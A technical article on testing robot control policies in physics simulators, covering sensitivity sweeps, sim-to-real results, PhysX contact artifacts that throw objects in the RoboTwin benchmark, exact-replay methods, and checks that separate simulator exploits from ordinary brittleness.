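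Wider randomization would not necessarily have helped. When the researchers compared three sets of ranges, the middle set gave the most accurate forward walking in the nominal MuJoCo test, with an error of 0.20 meters per second. The error was 0.27 with the wide ranges and 0.35 with the narrow ones.

Training also didn't include soft ground. The researchers raised MuJoCo's contact time constant to 0.1 seconds, five times the default, which makes the contact 25 times softer. By the earlier formula for resting depth, an object would sink about a centimeter instead of 0.39 millimeters. They also made the terrain rough and changed the shape and mass of the feet. At a commanded 0.8 meters per second, all three policies trained with domain randomization fell within 6 seconds. Two of the three force-injection policies fell, one after 12 seconds and the other after 52. The random-network policies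 all lasted the full 60 seconds, averaging 0.47 meters per second. Because the ground, terrain and feet changed together, the falls can't be attributed to contact stiffness.

On the real TOCABI, the three methods performed about equally well on a laboratory floor. The researchers then fitted different feet that added 3 kilograms each, mounted extra batteries and had the robot walk over a gym mat 6 centimeters thick. Every policy trained with domain randomization fell, some of the force-injection policies succeeded, and all of the random-network policies succeeded. The methods ranked in the same order on the simulated soft ground, which is the study's best evidence that testing outside the training simulator's model can predict failures on hardware. The researchers did not run a hardware equivalent of the joint-spring test.

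### Jumping with the wrong mass

A policy trained without randomization can have a wide profile if another part of the control system compensates for the change. In *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Omnidirectional 3D Jumping in Quadruped Robots*, Bussola, Focchi and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that makes one decision per jump. It chooses the path and speed of the robot's body up to takeoff, and a conventional controller moves the joints to follow that path.

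The researchers trained the policy at fixed parameter values and tested it in a different simulator on the Go1, a 13-kilogram quadruped. Each test consisted of 100 forward jumps of 40 centimeters. In one test, every jump used a random mass up to 50% above or below the default, while the controller still compensated for the default weight. In another, they added random damping to the joints, which had none by default.

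Changing the mass barely affected landing accuracy. The average landing error was 1.4 centimeters, compared with 1.3 at nominal settings (1.5 in the researchers' discussion of the results). The standard deviation was also small, at 0.7 centimeters, so the low average was not just the result of positive and negative errors canceling out. With added damping, the average error rose to 5.9 centimeters. On a larger robot, the Aliengo, changing the mass raised the error from 1.0 to 1.4 centimeters, and adding damping raised it to 4.4.

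Projectile motion helps explain the difference. Once the robot is in the air, its landing point depends on its position and velocity at takeoff, so a heavier robot lands in the same place if the controller still reaches the planned takeoff velocity. Damping resists the fast leg extension just before takeoff, which can reduce takeoff speed. On level ground, the length of a jump grows roughly with the square of takeoff speed, so a 5% loss of speed would shorten a 40-centimeter jump by about 4 centimeters.

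The average error over random damping values understates the error at the highest damping, which a sweep would have measured directly. If the error grows linearly from 1.3 centimeters and averages 5.9, it reaches about 10.5 centimeters at the highest damping, a quarter of the jump. Linear growth would give a standard deviation of 2.7 centimeters, close to the reported 2.3.

In ten forward jumps on hardware, the Go1's average error was 1.0 centimeter, so it showed no sign of the weakness. The Aliengo landed short, with an average error of 4.6 centimeters, close to its result with simulated damping. Bussola and colleagues suspect the cause was friction that the controller didn't compensate for. The damping test showed that joint resistance was the weak point, but it could not predict which robot would have the problem.

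### A soft arm that needed soft contact

Contact stiffness had a larger effect in a simulation of a soft robot arm. In *Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping*, Choi, Tong and Huang (2025) trained policies in two simulators, Elastica and DisMech, and ran each policy in both. The arm is a flexible rod 1 meter long and 10 centimeters thick. Two of the four tasks involved no contact. In the other two, the arm had to reach past rigid obstacles, in one case through a gap 12 centimeters wide.

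On the tasks without contact, the policies trained in Elastica lost less than 10% of their return when run in DisMech. They failed completely on the narrow gap and lost more than 40% on the other obstacle task. Choi and colleagues blame Elastica's contact model, in which resistance begins slightly above an obstacle's surface and builds gradually, so the arm can sink noticeably into the obstacle. In DisMech, resistance rises much more steeply.

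To test this explanation, the researchers softened DisMech's contacts to resemble Elastica's, without changing the policies. Performance recovered almost entirely. On the narrow gap, the policies scored 40.3, compared with 41.2 in Elastica. This is strong evidence that the policies depended on soft contact, although the researchers simultaneously changed the contact stiffness and the distance over which the force builds up.

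A policy that squeezed through the gap by sinking into the obstacles would be using a simulator exploit. The policies may instead have learned how hard to push against a soft surface, which would be ordinary brittleness. Choi and colleagues don't report how far the arm sank in during successful runs, and they judged DisMech's contact more realistic by eye, without comparing it to a physical arm. Policies trained in DisMech worked in Elastica without adjustment, so only the policies trained in Elastica depended on their original simulator.

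## RoboTwin: rerunning recorded episodes with one parameter changed

The soft arm's contact problem showed up only in average scores, and nobody reported what happened at any single contact. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues followed individual contacts through to the success or failure of the episode. They examined frozen policies on five robot benchmarks and ran most of their experiments on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Their two main policies there were LingBot-VA, which predicts future video along with its actions, and HyVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into actions.

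### A can thrown from its basket

In one RoboTwin episode, LingBot-VA puts a can into a basket and lets go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure. The 10-gram can gains about 2.4 joules in the jump, enough to lift it nearly 25 meters. A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the jump happens between two camera frames.

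The researchers' program, SimuGuard, records the motion, contacts and motor commands at every physics step. It flags objects that suddenly start moving at a contact, then discards cases that a fall or a push from the robot would explain. The researchers call the rest contact artifacts. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, and none of 20 comparison clips in which the motion was fast or was nearly flagged. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags were correct, so the researchers corrected those scores by human review.

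Artifacts were concentrated in five tasks that involve placing or stacking objects in thin-walled baskets and bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of its 146 failures contained one.

### Replaying an episode exactly

Rerunning an episode with one parameter changed is informative only if rerunning it unchanged gives the same result. In PhysX, the NVIDIA physics engine behind RoboTwin, resuming from a state saved just before the throw doesn't reproduce the episode exactly, because PhysX carries internal contact data from one step to the next and a saved scene doesn't include it. NVIDIA's *PhysX Limitations* therefore recommends restarting from the beginning. When Zhou and colleagues resumed from states saved during contact, the objects ended up millimeters to centimeters away from their recorded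 paths.

SimuGuard instead rebuilds the scene from its random seed and replays the recorded motor commands from the first step. In a check of 96 failures, covering 2.42 million physics steps, every recorded number matched.

Exact replay also requires some values that are easy to overlook. RoboTwin's success check uses how far the robot was commanded to open its gripper, a value that is not part of the physics. Without it, only 7 of 12 failed bowl-stacking episodes had the same outcome on replay. On LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, replay also needs the contact solver's starting guess at each step. All 400 replays matched with the recorded guesses, and none of 33 matched without them.

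The researchers first changed one parameter for the whole replay, but this could not tell the parameters apart. LingBot-VA had failed the can task in 23 of 90 episodes, 21 with an artifact and 2 without. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping objects to 1 meter per second turned 19 of the 21 failures with an artifact into successes. Making the can ten times heavier did the same for 17, and adding solver iterations did so for 14. But the speed limit and the heavier can also turned both failures without an artifact into successes, and the extra iterations did so for one of them. The throw described above comes about 44 seconds into its episode, and by then a change present from the start can have altered the grasp and everything after it.

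They then switched the change on 0.1 seconds before the first artifact. Everything up to that point was identical to the recording, which SimuGuard verified. The results for the can task were:

| Change | Failures that passed, of 21 | Median peak speed of the can (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact offset cut from 10 to 1 mm | 19 | 0.91 |
| Overlap-removal speed limited to 1 m/s | 18 | 1.39 |
| Can mass raised from 10 to 100 g | 14 | 3.72 |
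| More solver iterations | 12 | 11.20 |

The contact offset sets how close two surfaces must come before PhysX computes contacts between them. The median speeds also include 16 successful episodes that contained an artifact.

The number of failures that become successes doesn't reliably identify the cause. With more solver iterations, 12 failures became successes, but the can still shot away at a median of 11 meters per second. A thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket, which is how some of the 16 episodes could succeed despite an artifact. Any change that sends the can in a different direction may therefore make a few failed episodes succeed by luck. The can's speed is better evidence because it measures the ejection directly.

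In both kinds of replay, the robot repeats its recorded commands even if the can is no longer where it was. The researchers also ran closed-loop reruns, in which the policy starts again on the same seed and chooses new actions under the changed parameter. These show how the policy responds to the change, but the policy samples its actions at random, so a different outcome on one seed may come from the sampling rather than the parameter.

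### Three hundred cans without a robot

To study how an engine removes an overlap, the researchers took the robot out of the scene. They placed the can at rest in 300 random poses near the recorded one, and 288 of these poses overlapped the basket by at least 5 millimeters. Each simulation ran for half a second. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 meter per second and traveled at least 4 centimeters.

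| Engine and setting | Thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Distance (cm) | Time to remove overlap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 155 | 2.6 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 | 73 | 3.3 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 200 | 1.4 |
| PhysX, removal speed at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 10 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, removal speed at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 3.7 | 169 |
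| MuJoCo, contact time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 | 2.8 | 38.6 |
| MuJoCo, contact time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 | 3.8 | 10.6 |

PhysX tries to remove an overlap between objects within one time step. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that objects created in overlap may "explode" for this reason. Moving a can 20 millimeters in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5 meters per second, and the can keeps that speed after the overlap is gone.

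Mass doesn't enter this calculation because the engine applies whatever impulse the separation requires, so a heavier can made almost no difference to the throw rate. At the exit speeds in the table, the 100-gram can receives about six times as much energy as the 10-gram one. A sweep of throw rate against mass would be nearly flat, even though the throw is entirely a simulation error.

The can's exit speed almost doubled when the test raised two PhysX settings together, position iterations from 10 to 32 and velocity iterations from 1 to 8. More solver iterations usually make a simulation more accurate because the solver satisfies its contact rules more closely. But one of the rules here is to remove the overlap at once, so extra iterations can apply this faulty rule more fully. NVIDIA suggests extra velocity iterations as a possible remedy because they remove some of the added energy, but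 they did not prevent the speed increase in this combination.

General tuning advice would not have led to the answer quickly either. For poor collisions with one type of detailed mesh, NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* recommends a larger contact offset, heavier objects, more position passes and a lower removal speed. RoboTwin's can and basket use a different type of collision shape. For them, a smaller contact offset helped, and only the lower removal speed worked as recommended.

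A removal limit of 1 meter per second spread the correction over about four steps. Most cans still counted as thrown because their exit speed of 1.36 meters per second was just above the cutoff, but the median distance fell from 155 to 10 centimeters. At a limit of 0.1 meters per second, no can counted as thrown. That result was nearly inevitable, since a can pushed out at that speed has little chance of reaching the cutoff of 1 meter per second. The distance is more informative. It was 3.7 centimeters, little more than the can needed to leave the wall.

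By the earlier formulas, cutting MuJoCo's contact time constant from 20 to 8 milliseconds should raise the exit speed by a factor of 2.5 if the motion is smooth, but the measured factor was 3.6. The coarse time step probably explains much of the difference. Eight milliseconds is only two physics steps, so the first push lasts a whole step before the damping can respond. Applying the formulas in 4-millisecond steps raises the predicted factor to about 3.2.

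The contact setting therefore caused the rise from 5% to 42% thrown, since the can, basket and starting poses were the same. The failure was still much milder than in PhysX, as the median distance increased by only a centimeter. Bullet, a third engine, pushed the can out of a 20-millimeter overlap at 1.02 meters per second by default, and at 10.22 when the researchers raised its error correction to 0.8. How fast an engine separates objects therefore depends on its settings as well as its contact model.

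### An overlap that did not exist

The 300 poses tested what PhysX does with a real overlap, but the recorded episode had none. The can and the basket wall were apart just before the throw, yet one step later PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 millimeters. The can had moved less than a millimeter during that step, so it could not have sunk in that far. Across 99 artifacts on the can task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimeters. In the episodes the researchers traced, the two pieces reported as overlapping were typically 15 millimeters apart.

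The error comes from the way PhysX measures distance. It represents the can and basket as collections of convex pieces, 22 for the can and 54 for the basket. For each nearby pair of pieces, an algorithm called GJK builds simple shapes such as line segments and triangles, and refines them until it finds the two closest points. A triangle with almost no area is useless for this purpose, so the code replaces it with a line segment. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, does this to a triangle with corners a, b and c when

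|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where lengths are in meters. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area. The threshold is the same for a truck and a teacup, and on small objects it rejects perfectly good triangles. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimeters gives 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, just below the threshold of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The piece of basket wall in the recorded throw measured 12 by 20 by 15 millimeters.

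After rejecting such a triangle, the algorithm can stop early and return points that aren't the closest ones. PhysX then treats the far face of a piece as the near one and places the can inside the wall, at a depth equal to the real gap plus the thickness of the piece. PhysX can therefore report a deeper overlap when the objects are further apart.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which the right triangle would reach only if its two sides were about a third of a millimeter long. Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code outside the simulator on 20 recorded false contacts. The code reproduced all 20 with the old threshold and none with the new one, while four real contacts kept their depth. This is much more direct evidence of a simulator error than a change in success rate, because two separated pieces do not overlap, whatever the policy did.

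The false contact also explains the effect of the contact offset. Each surface has an offset of 10 millimeters by default, so PhysX may examine pieces that are 15 millimeters apart. With offsets of 1 millimeter, it is much less likely to do so, and only 4 of the 37 can episodes kept an artifact. Stacked bowls touch or nearly touch, so a smaller offset doesn't stop PhysX from running the faulty calculation on their pieces, and 6 of 12 bowl episodes still had an artifact.

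Limiting the removal speed softens the response to the false contact but doesn't remove the contact. The response is also a problem when the overlap is real. In a separate test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and overlapped it by 32 millimeters. PhysX ejected the light cube at 63 meters per second, and the new threshold made no difference. In MuJoCo, nothing in the same scene moved faster than free fall would allow.

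MuJoCo can report false depths too. In one LIBERO episode, it reported a contact 243 millimeters deep between a mug and part of a microwave, although its own distance calculation gave 1.4 millimeters. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 meters per second, and the episode failed. Artifacts were rare on the two MuJoCo benchmarks, occurring in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes.

### Which outcomes the artifacts decided

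To correct the scores, the researchers replayed every flagged episode on the five tasks with the removal speed limited to 1 meter per second. They kept the change as narrow as possible by applying the limit only to the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the first artifact to 0.2 seconds after it.

On the rerun, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an artifact passed, and 10 of its 19 successes with an artifact failed. The net gain of 11 episodes raised its success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. HyVLA gained four episodes and lost three, which raised its rate from 90% to 91%. So the artifacts could help a policy as well as hurt it, and most of the changes cancel out in the overall score.

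If a recorded success fails when replayed with the changed parameter, that doesn't prove the policy needed the artifact. The can may end up somewhere else after the change, while the robot still follows commands meant for the can's old position. The policy might have corrected for this if it had been receiving camera images. The researchers therefore describe the result as a measure of how sensitive the recorded episode is to the change.

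They also applied the limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, 123 successes and 10 failures, and no outcome changed. This is strong evidence that the limit doesn't make successful episodes fail. But 10 failures are too few to rule out that it turns up to about 28% of ordinary failures into successes. The limit also took effect when the gripper first touched the object, whereas most of the placement errors it was meant to correct happen later.

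The result depends on how long the limit lasts. When it applied to every object until the end of the episode, 32 of the 40 failures passed, compared with 21 under the short limit. The can episodes with an artifact had about four separate events each, so the short limit may miss later ejections. The long limit also covers those, but it may change contacts unrelated to ejections.

These results don't show that the policies learned to seek out the error. RoboTwin first runs a scripted demonstration on each seed, with exact knowledge of where the objects are, and scores the policy only if the demonstration succeeds. The script can't have learned to trigger a fault, yet it failed on 22 seeds of the can task, and 16 of those failures contained an artifact. Thirteen passed with the removal speed limited until the end. Artifacts were also far more common in LingBot-VA's failures (52 of 190 across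 all 50 tasks) than in its successes (28 of 1,870). The reverse would be more likely if training had rewarded the policy for causing them. In these episodes, a simulator error decided the outcome of mostly sensible behavior. The engineers judged that the robot had been on track before 38 of the 40 flagged events on the can task.

### The repaired engine

The researchers next changed the threshold itself in a copy of the simulator. Replay was unsuitable for this test because the threshold also affects ordinary contacts while the robot grasps an object, so the replays drifted from the recording long before the artifact. On the five tasks, 27 of 197 successes without an artifact failed when replayed in the repaired copy, because the recorded commands no longer fit the slightly different motion.

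They used closed-loop reruns instead, with 20 episodes on each of the five tasks. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes in the repaired engine and 89 in the released one, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. Only 83 seeds were the same in both engines. On those, eight episodes succeeded only in the repaired engine and two only in the released one. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The larger HyVLA test is more convincing. In 200 further episodes per engine, HyVLA's successes rose from 179 to 196 and the number of artifacts fell from 30 to zero.

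On 39 other RoboTwin tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes with the new threshold and 721 with the old one, so the repair did not make every task easier.

Zhou and colleagues also compared five models on a real two-armed robot, and report that the repaired engine ranks them in the same order. The released engine had put HyVLA first, although it came fourth on the robot. This evidence is thin because each model had only 30 real trials, and the top four scored between 20 and 24. HyVLA's place in the repaired ranking also depends on which episodes are counted. Its 94 successes in 100 put it just below a model with 95, but including the 200 further episodes raises its rate to 96.7% and moves it above that model. On RoboDojo, another benchmark that uses PhysX, removing artifacts did not change the order of the eight models that the researchers compared with published real-robot results.

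### When the change alters the task

Limiting removal speed for whole closed-loop episodes, which looks like an easier repair than editing the engine, helped with the can and the bowls but not with every task. LingBot-VA's successes on the can task rose from 67 to 81 of 90. On a task that involves placing various objects in a basket, its success rate fell from 90% to 50% (18 to 10 of 20 episodes), and HyVLA's fell from 95% to 45%.

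Only one of LingBot-VA's 20 episodes with the limit contained an artifact, so artifacts can't account for its decline. The limit applies to every contact, including those between the fingers and the object, and the researchers conclude that it changes the task, though they don't identify which contact is responsible. The manual page for a similar setting in the Unity game engine, *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, warns that if the limit is too low, the engine may fail to separate overlapping objects. A gripper that can't get free of an object would have trouble putting it down, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

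A tester who saw only the drop from 90% to 50% might take it as a sign that the policy relied on violent overlap removal. To check, the tester would need to know whether the task was still possible with the limit on. The scripted demonstration could have helped, but the researchers ran it with the limit off. The replays are less prone to this problem because they apply the limit only briefly and leave the rest of the episode unchanged.

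The effect of increasing mass differed between tests. In the stress test, a tenfold increase changed the throw rate by one percentage point. Applying the increase just before the artifact turned 14 of 21 failures into successes. In closed loop, it raised LingBot-VA's success on the can task from 74.4% to 95.6%, more than the removal limit did. A heavier can may be easier to place, or it may stay in the basket more often because PhysX throws it less far. A closed-loop sweep over mass would have made the policy appear to struggle with light cans, even though the false contact depends only on the shapes and positions of the pieces.

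Part of any closed-loop improvement may also come from giving the policy a second try. The researchers replayed the 21 failed can episodes up to one second before the artifact, then let LingBot-VA take over with the physics unchanged. Ten succeeded. When they capped the object's speed, 15 succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Without the unchanged runs for comparison, all 15 successes would have seemed to be due to the cap.

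## Telling a simulator exploit from ordinary brittleness

Zhou and colleagues could trace the thrown can to a false contact because they had a record of every physics step and could run the engine's contact code separately. A tester who has only a sensitivity profile has much less evidence, and could mistake ordinary brittleness for an exploit or miss a real simulation error. The hopper's narrow peaks, for example, were probably ordinary brittleness, while the RoboTwin can's throw rate hardly changed with added mass even though the throws were simulation errors.

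### What a narrow peak can establish

Let J(π, θ, h) be the return of policy π in a simulator with physical parameter θ and time step h. It has two parts:

J(π, θ, h) = J₀(π, θ) + e(π, θ, h)

J₀ is the return the policy would earn if the simulator solved its equations exactly, and e is the contribution of numerical error. A policy that exploits numerical error has a large positive e at the training value of θ. A brittle policy has e near zero, and its J₀ falls quickly as θ changes. A sweep over θ changes both J₀ and e but measures only their sum, so either policy can produce a narrow peak. This split and the four checks below are inferences from the cases, and none of them comes from a published protocol.

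A narrow peak is weak evidence of an exploit because brittle policies often have one even when they don't use an exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the policies from a training setup rely on an exploit, and that a narrow peak appears in 60% of those policies and 50% of the rest. Out of 1,000 policies, 60 with an exploit and 450 without would have a narrow peak. Finding a narrow peak would therefore raise the chance of an exploit only from 10% to about 12%.

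The peak does tell an engineer which property of the real robot to measure.

### Refining the solver

A smaller time step doesn't change J₀, so if the physics stays the same, a change in the average return must come from e. With many integration methods, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step. If a policy's average return were 1,000 with a 4-millisecond step, 800 with 2 and 700 with 1, the returns would be approaching about 600, and numerical error would account for 400 of the original 1,000. Real returns are rarely this smooth, because a small error can determine whether a robot falls.

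If a test changes the timestep but is meant to keep the physics the same, the policy must still act at the same rate and delays must stay the same in milliseconds. MuJoCo's lower limit on the contact time constant also shrinks with the timestep, so halving the timestep can make a contact up to four times as stiff. A policy that then fails may be reacting to the stiffer contact.

Refining the simulation can also make an error worse, as extra solver iterations did with the can. Because PhysX tries to remove an overlap within one time step, halving the step should double the speed at which it separates the objects. A tester should therefore treat any large change in the return, including an increase, as a warning.

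A policy that passes this check may still exploit an error in the model itself. For example, the triangle threshold that causes RoboTwin's false contacts is a fixed number in the collision code and doesn't depend on the time step. J₀ includes any benefit the policy gets from such an error.

### Retraining at the changed setting

If a policy's return drops at a new friction value, retraining at that value shows whether the policy depended on the old friction or the task became harder. The optimality gap is based on the same comparison. But the original policy may have used an exploit even if retraining restores the return, because the same exploit may also work at the new friction.

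Retraining is more informative after a change to the solver. If a policy fails at a smaller time step but a new policy trained at that step earns the old return, that return can be earned without the numerical error. If repeated retraining doesn't recover the old return, it probably depended on the error.

One failed training run is not enough evidence of an exploit. If a third of runs normally succeed, five in a row would fail by chance 13% of the time, and it takes eight failures to bring that probability below 5%. The new runs also need as much simulated experience as the original, so cutting the time step to a quarter takes about four times as much computing.

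The tester should also compare the new policy's motion with the original's, because an exploit is specific to a behavior and the new policy may recover the return by moving differently. For example, the success of the soft arm's stiff-contact policies doesn't show how the soft-contact ones got through the narrow gap.

### Looking at what drives the motion

When a brittle policy fails, its motion usually gets worse in a way that makes physical sense, such as a foot slipping as the leg pushes. When a simulator error disappears, the robot may keep making the same movement, but it no longer has the same effect. With a fine enough time step, one of Sims's swimmers should still twitch but no longer shoot through the water.

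Energy accounting can make this distinction measurable. Over any stretch of motion, let ΔE be the change in the system's kinetic and stored energy, including gravity and springs, and let W be the work done by motors and outside forces. Then calculate

r = ΔE − W

Friction and damping can only remove energy from a robot on fixed ground, so r should be zero or negative. If r is positive by more than rounding error, the simulator has created energy.

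SimuGuard uses speed instead. It checks for an object that touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 meters per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 meters per second in one 4-millisecond step, an acceleration of about nine times gravity. The object must then travel at least 4 centimeters within 240 milliseconds, either in free flight or in violent contact with its container.

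To rule out ordinary falls, SimuGuard keeps an event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times the free-fall speed for the height it dropped. For a 20-centimeter drop, the threshold is about 3 meters per second. A similar rule discards events in which the object was carried along by something the robot pushed. Zhou and colleagues used human review as the final standard because these rules don't measure the work done on the object.

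Both methods can miss errors that add neither energy nor speed. Zhou and colleagues found objects that stuck to an open gripper in another benchmark, RoboLab. The learned simulator in the ANYmal D audit rewarded postures that should have led to a fall, and a tester could not find that error by looking for sudden jumps.

If it remains unclear what caused the outcome of some episodes, the tester can report a range of success rates. Zhou and colleagues calculated the success rate twice, counting every episode with an artifact first as a failure and then as a success. On the five container tasks, this gave 75.8% to 98.5% for LingBot-VA and 86% to 96% for HyVLA. The range is valid only if the detector missed nothing that affected the other episodes.

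### Comparing the drop with real uncertainty

A collapse matters for a particular robot only if the real parameter could plausibly reach the value that causes it. If a policy fails at a friction of 0.3 but every floor the robot will encounter has a friction between 0.7 and 0.9, the weakness may be harmless. The policy's expected success rate is the average of its success rates across the plausible values, weighted by how likely each value is.

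Checking whether a policy fails within the plausible range of a physical parameter measures risk but gives little evidence about the cause. A policy that relies on an exploit can work throughout that range and still fail on the first real robot. Solver parameters have no real-world values to compare with, so a policy's strong dependence on one needs an explanation even if the policy fails only far from the default.

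### A worked example with two invented policies

The numbers in this example are invented. Policy A makes a 12-kilogram quadruped walk at 1 meter per second, and policy B makes it run at 3. A rollout succeeds if the robot holds its speed for 20 seconds. Both policies were trained with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a 4-millisecond time step, and each test has 200 rollouts.

| Test | Policy A | Policy B |
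|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 92% | 94% |
| Friction 0.7 | 86% | 93% |
| Friction 0.5 | 22% | 91% |
| Time step 2 ms | 90% | 33% |
| Time step 1 ms | 91% | 5% |
| Mean of eight new policies trained and tested at friction 0.5 | 88% | not needed |
| Mean of eight new policies trained and tested at 1 ms | not needed | 7% |
| Energy created per stride at 4, 2 and 1 ms | below 0.1 J at each | 4, 2 and 1 J |

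A friction sweep alone would make B look like the safer policy, because it wouldn't show that B's success depends on the simulator's time step. B also gains energy that has no physical source. At a 4-millisecond step, it gains an extra 4 joules per stride, enough to lift the robot 3.4 centimeters. This energy halves each time the step halves, as a typical integration error would. New policies trained at 1 millisecond can't hold the required speed, so the best explanation is that B exploits an integration error.

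Policy A is more likely to be brittle than to be exploiting the simulator. It barely responds to smaller time steps, and new policies can walk on the slippery floor. The step test doesn't rule out some dependence on numerical error, because with 200 rollouts per setting, the fall from 92% to 90% is compatible with a true loss of up to about 8 percentage points. A's failure at a friction of 0.5 would rule out using it on a wet floor with that friction, but not on a real floor with a measured friction between 0.7 and 0.9.

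The verdict on B would be in doubt if the smaller physics step had also changed something else. For example, if the program stores motor delay as five physics steps, the delay would fall from 20 milliseconds to 5, and B might fail because its timing no longer fits. Rerunning B with the delay fixed at 20 milliseconds would show whether this was the cause. The eight new training runs could also have failed because running is hard to learn. If another method trained the robot to run at 3 meters per second with a 1-millisecond step and no created energy, the task would be possible, and the main evidence against B would be its own energy gain.

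Failing a hardware test at the training friction would count against the verdict on A. The simulated motors might, for instance, deliver full torque at speeds where real motors weaken. That error would be present at every time step, and the policies retrained on the slippery floor could exploit it too. Energy accounting would not reveal it, because the simulator would record the impossible torque as ordinary motor work.

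### Replaying accepted trajectories

Testers can use less compute than full retraining requires by replaying trajectories they have already accepted as successes, with smaller time steps, tighter solver tolerances or perturbed contacts. Successes are worth rechecking because an exploit can make a policy appear to succeed.

The replay needs a complete record. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what to record for each episode of autonomous data collection, including the policy version, the random seed, the initial state and the commands after safety filtering. The list is for real machines, but a simulated replay needs much the same information, plus the engine's version and solver settings.

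The RoboTwin experiments are the best evidence for perturbing contacts, because briefly limiting how fast the simulator separates overlapping objects changed outcomes only in episodes with an artifact. However, those policies probably hadn't learned to cause the artifacts, so the experiments don't show that the method would catch a learned exploit.

The evidence for smaller steps and tighter tolerances is weaker. Extra iterations did not stop the can from being ejected. *Bounded-Fidelity Sim-as-Demo-Stage* (2026) tested MuJoCo time steps of 1, 2, 5 and 10 milliseconds, with 200 trials each. Runs that used contact forces diverged 98.5% of the time at every step size. Runs that positioned the object directly were identical throughout.

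Divergence in that experiment means that the recorded data did not match exactly. The difference could be in the last decimal place, so the result doesn't mean that 98.5% of the tasks failed. A tester therefore can't treat every mismatch after a change of time step as a sign of an exploit.

Ordinary successes can also fail on replay. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which replays real-robot recordings in simulation, explains that a slight error in an object's position can change the timing of a contact, so that a recording of a real success fails in simulation. About 14% of RoboTwin's artifact-free successes failed on replay in the repaired engine, so an exploit check that flagged 14% of accepted trajectories might have flagged only ordinary replay failures.

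*R2S-Eval* deals with the problem by moving the objects slightly and retrying, up to eight times, until a replay succeeds. This makes sense for finding a simulated match to a real recording, but it would be a poor exploit check. If each attempt had a 25% chance of success, about 90% of trajectories would pass within eight independent attempts. A tester should instead choose the perturbations in advance and report how many the trajectory succeeds under.

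### Policies trained on real-robot data

A policy trained only on recordings from real robots cannot have learned to exploit a simulator, though it may still benefit from a simulation error by accident. Such policies can serve as a comparison group that shows how sensitive a policy may be to changes in physical parameters without a learned exploit.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ran the best physical sweeps of policies trained on real data. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing these policies. They tested six policies that pick up an empty soda can, with can masses of 10, 20, 40 and 80 grams and gripper friction of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. For tasks with a cabinet drawer, they varied the friction in the drawer's joint from 0.0125 to 0.2.

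These changes moved success rates by at most 15%. The correlation between simulated and real success stayed between 0.957 and 0.990 on the can task, across all 16 combinations of mass and friction, and between 0.903 and 0.941 on the drawer tasks. The correlation would not change if every policy lost the same 15 percentage points, so a high correlation doesn't by itself show that the policies were robust. Li and colleagues don't give each policy's success rate at each setting, so readers can't plot how sensitive each policy was.

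The can task was also forgiving. Two fingers can hold a can of mass m if each presses with a force of at least m·g/(2μ). For an 80-gram can and a friction coefficient of 0.25, that is a light squeeze of about 1.6 newtons per finger. A policy trained in simulation that failed when the can went from 10 to 20 grams would stand out from this group, but we could infer little about a running robot from the comparison.

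The robot's own joints mattered more. Li and colleagues had fitted joint stiffness and damping so that the simulated arm followed recorded real motions. They then tried two less accurate settings and measured how badly the simulator misranked the policies. For each policy, they looked at the others that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it and took the largest gap in real performance. They then averaged these gaps across all policies. The average rose from 0.031 with the fitted settings to 0.070 and 0.100 with the less accurate ones. The 0.031 came entirely from the order of three policies with similar real success rates, between 85% and 92%.

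SIMPLER also shows that failure in a second simulator does not prove that a policy relies on an exploit. When Li and colleagues moved the can task from the SAPIEN simulator to Isaac Sim, the success rate of one policy, which had trained in neither, fell from 90% to 41%. Both simulators use PhysX, according to Zhou and colleagues, so differences in image rendering or robot control may explain more of the drop than the contact solver. The ANYmal D audit guarded against this problem by first showing that a known working policy could walk in the new simulator.

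More recent work has focused on what the robot sees. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested policies fine-tuned on real recordings from a robot arm. Its sensitivity analysis varied camera positions, object positions, lighting and textures, but not mass, friction, damping, latency or contact stiffness.

The analysis estimated which camera positions were most common among successful episodes. If s(θ) is the success rate at camera displacement θ and p(θ) is how often the test used that displacement, then

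p(θ | success) = s(θ)·p(θ) / Σ s(θ′)·p(θ′)

If the test uses all displacements equally often, this curve has the same shape as a sensitivity profile. It doesn't show the profile's height, because a policy that succeeds half as often at every displacement would produce the same curve.

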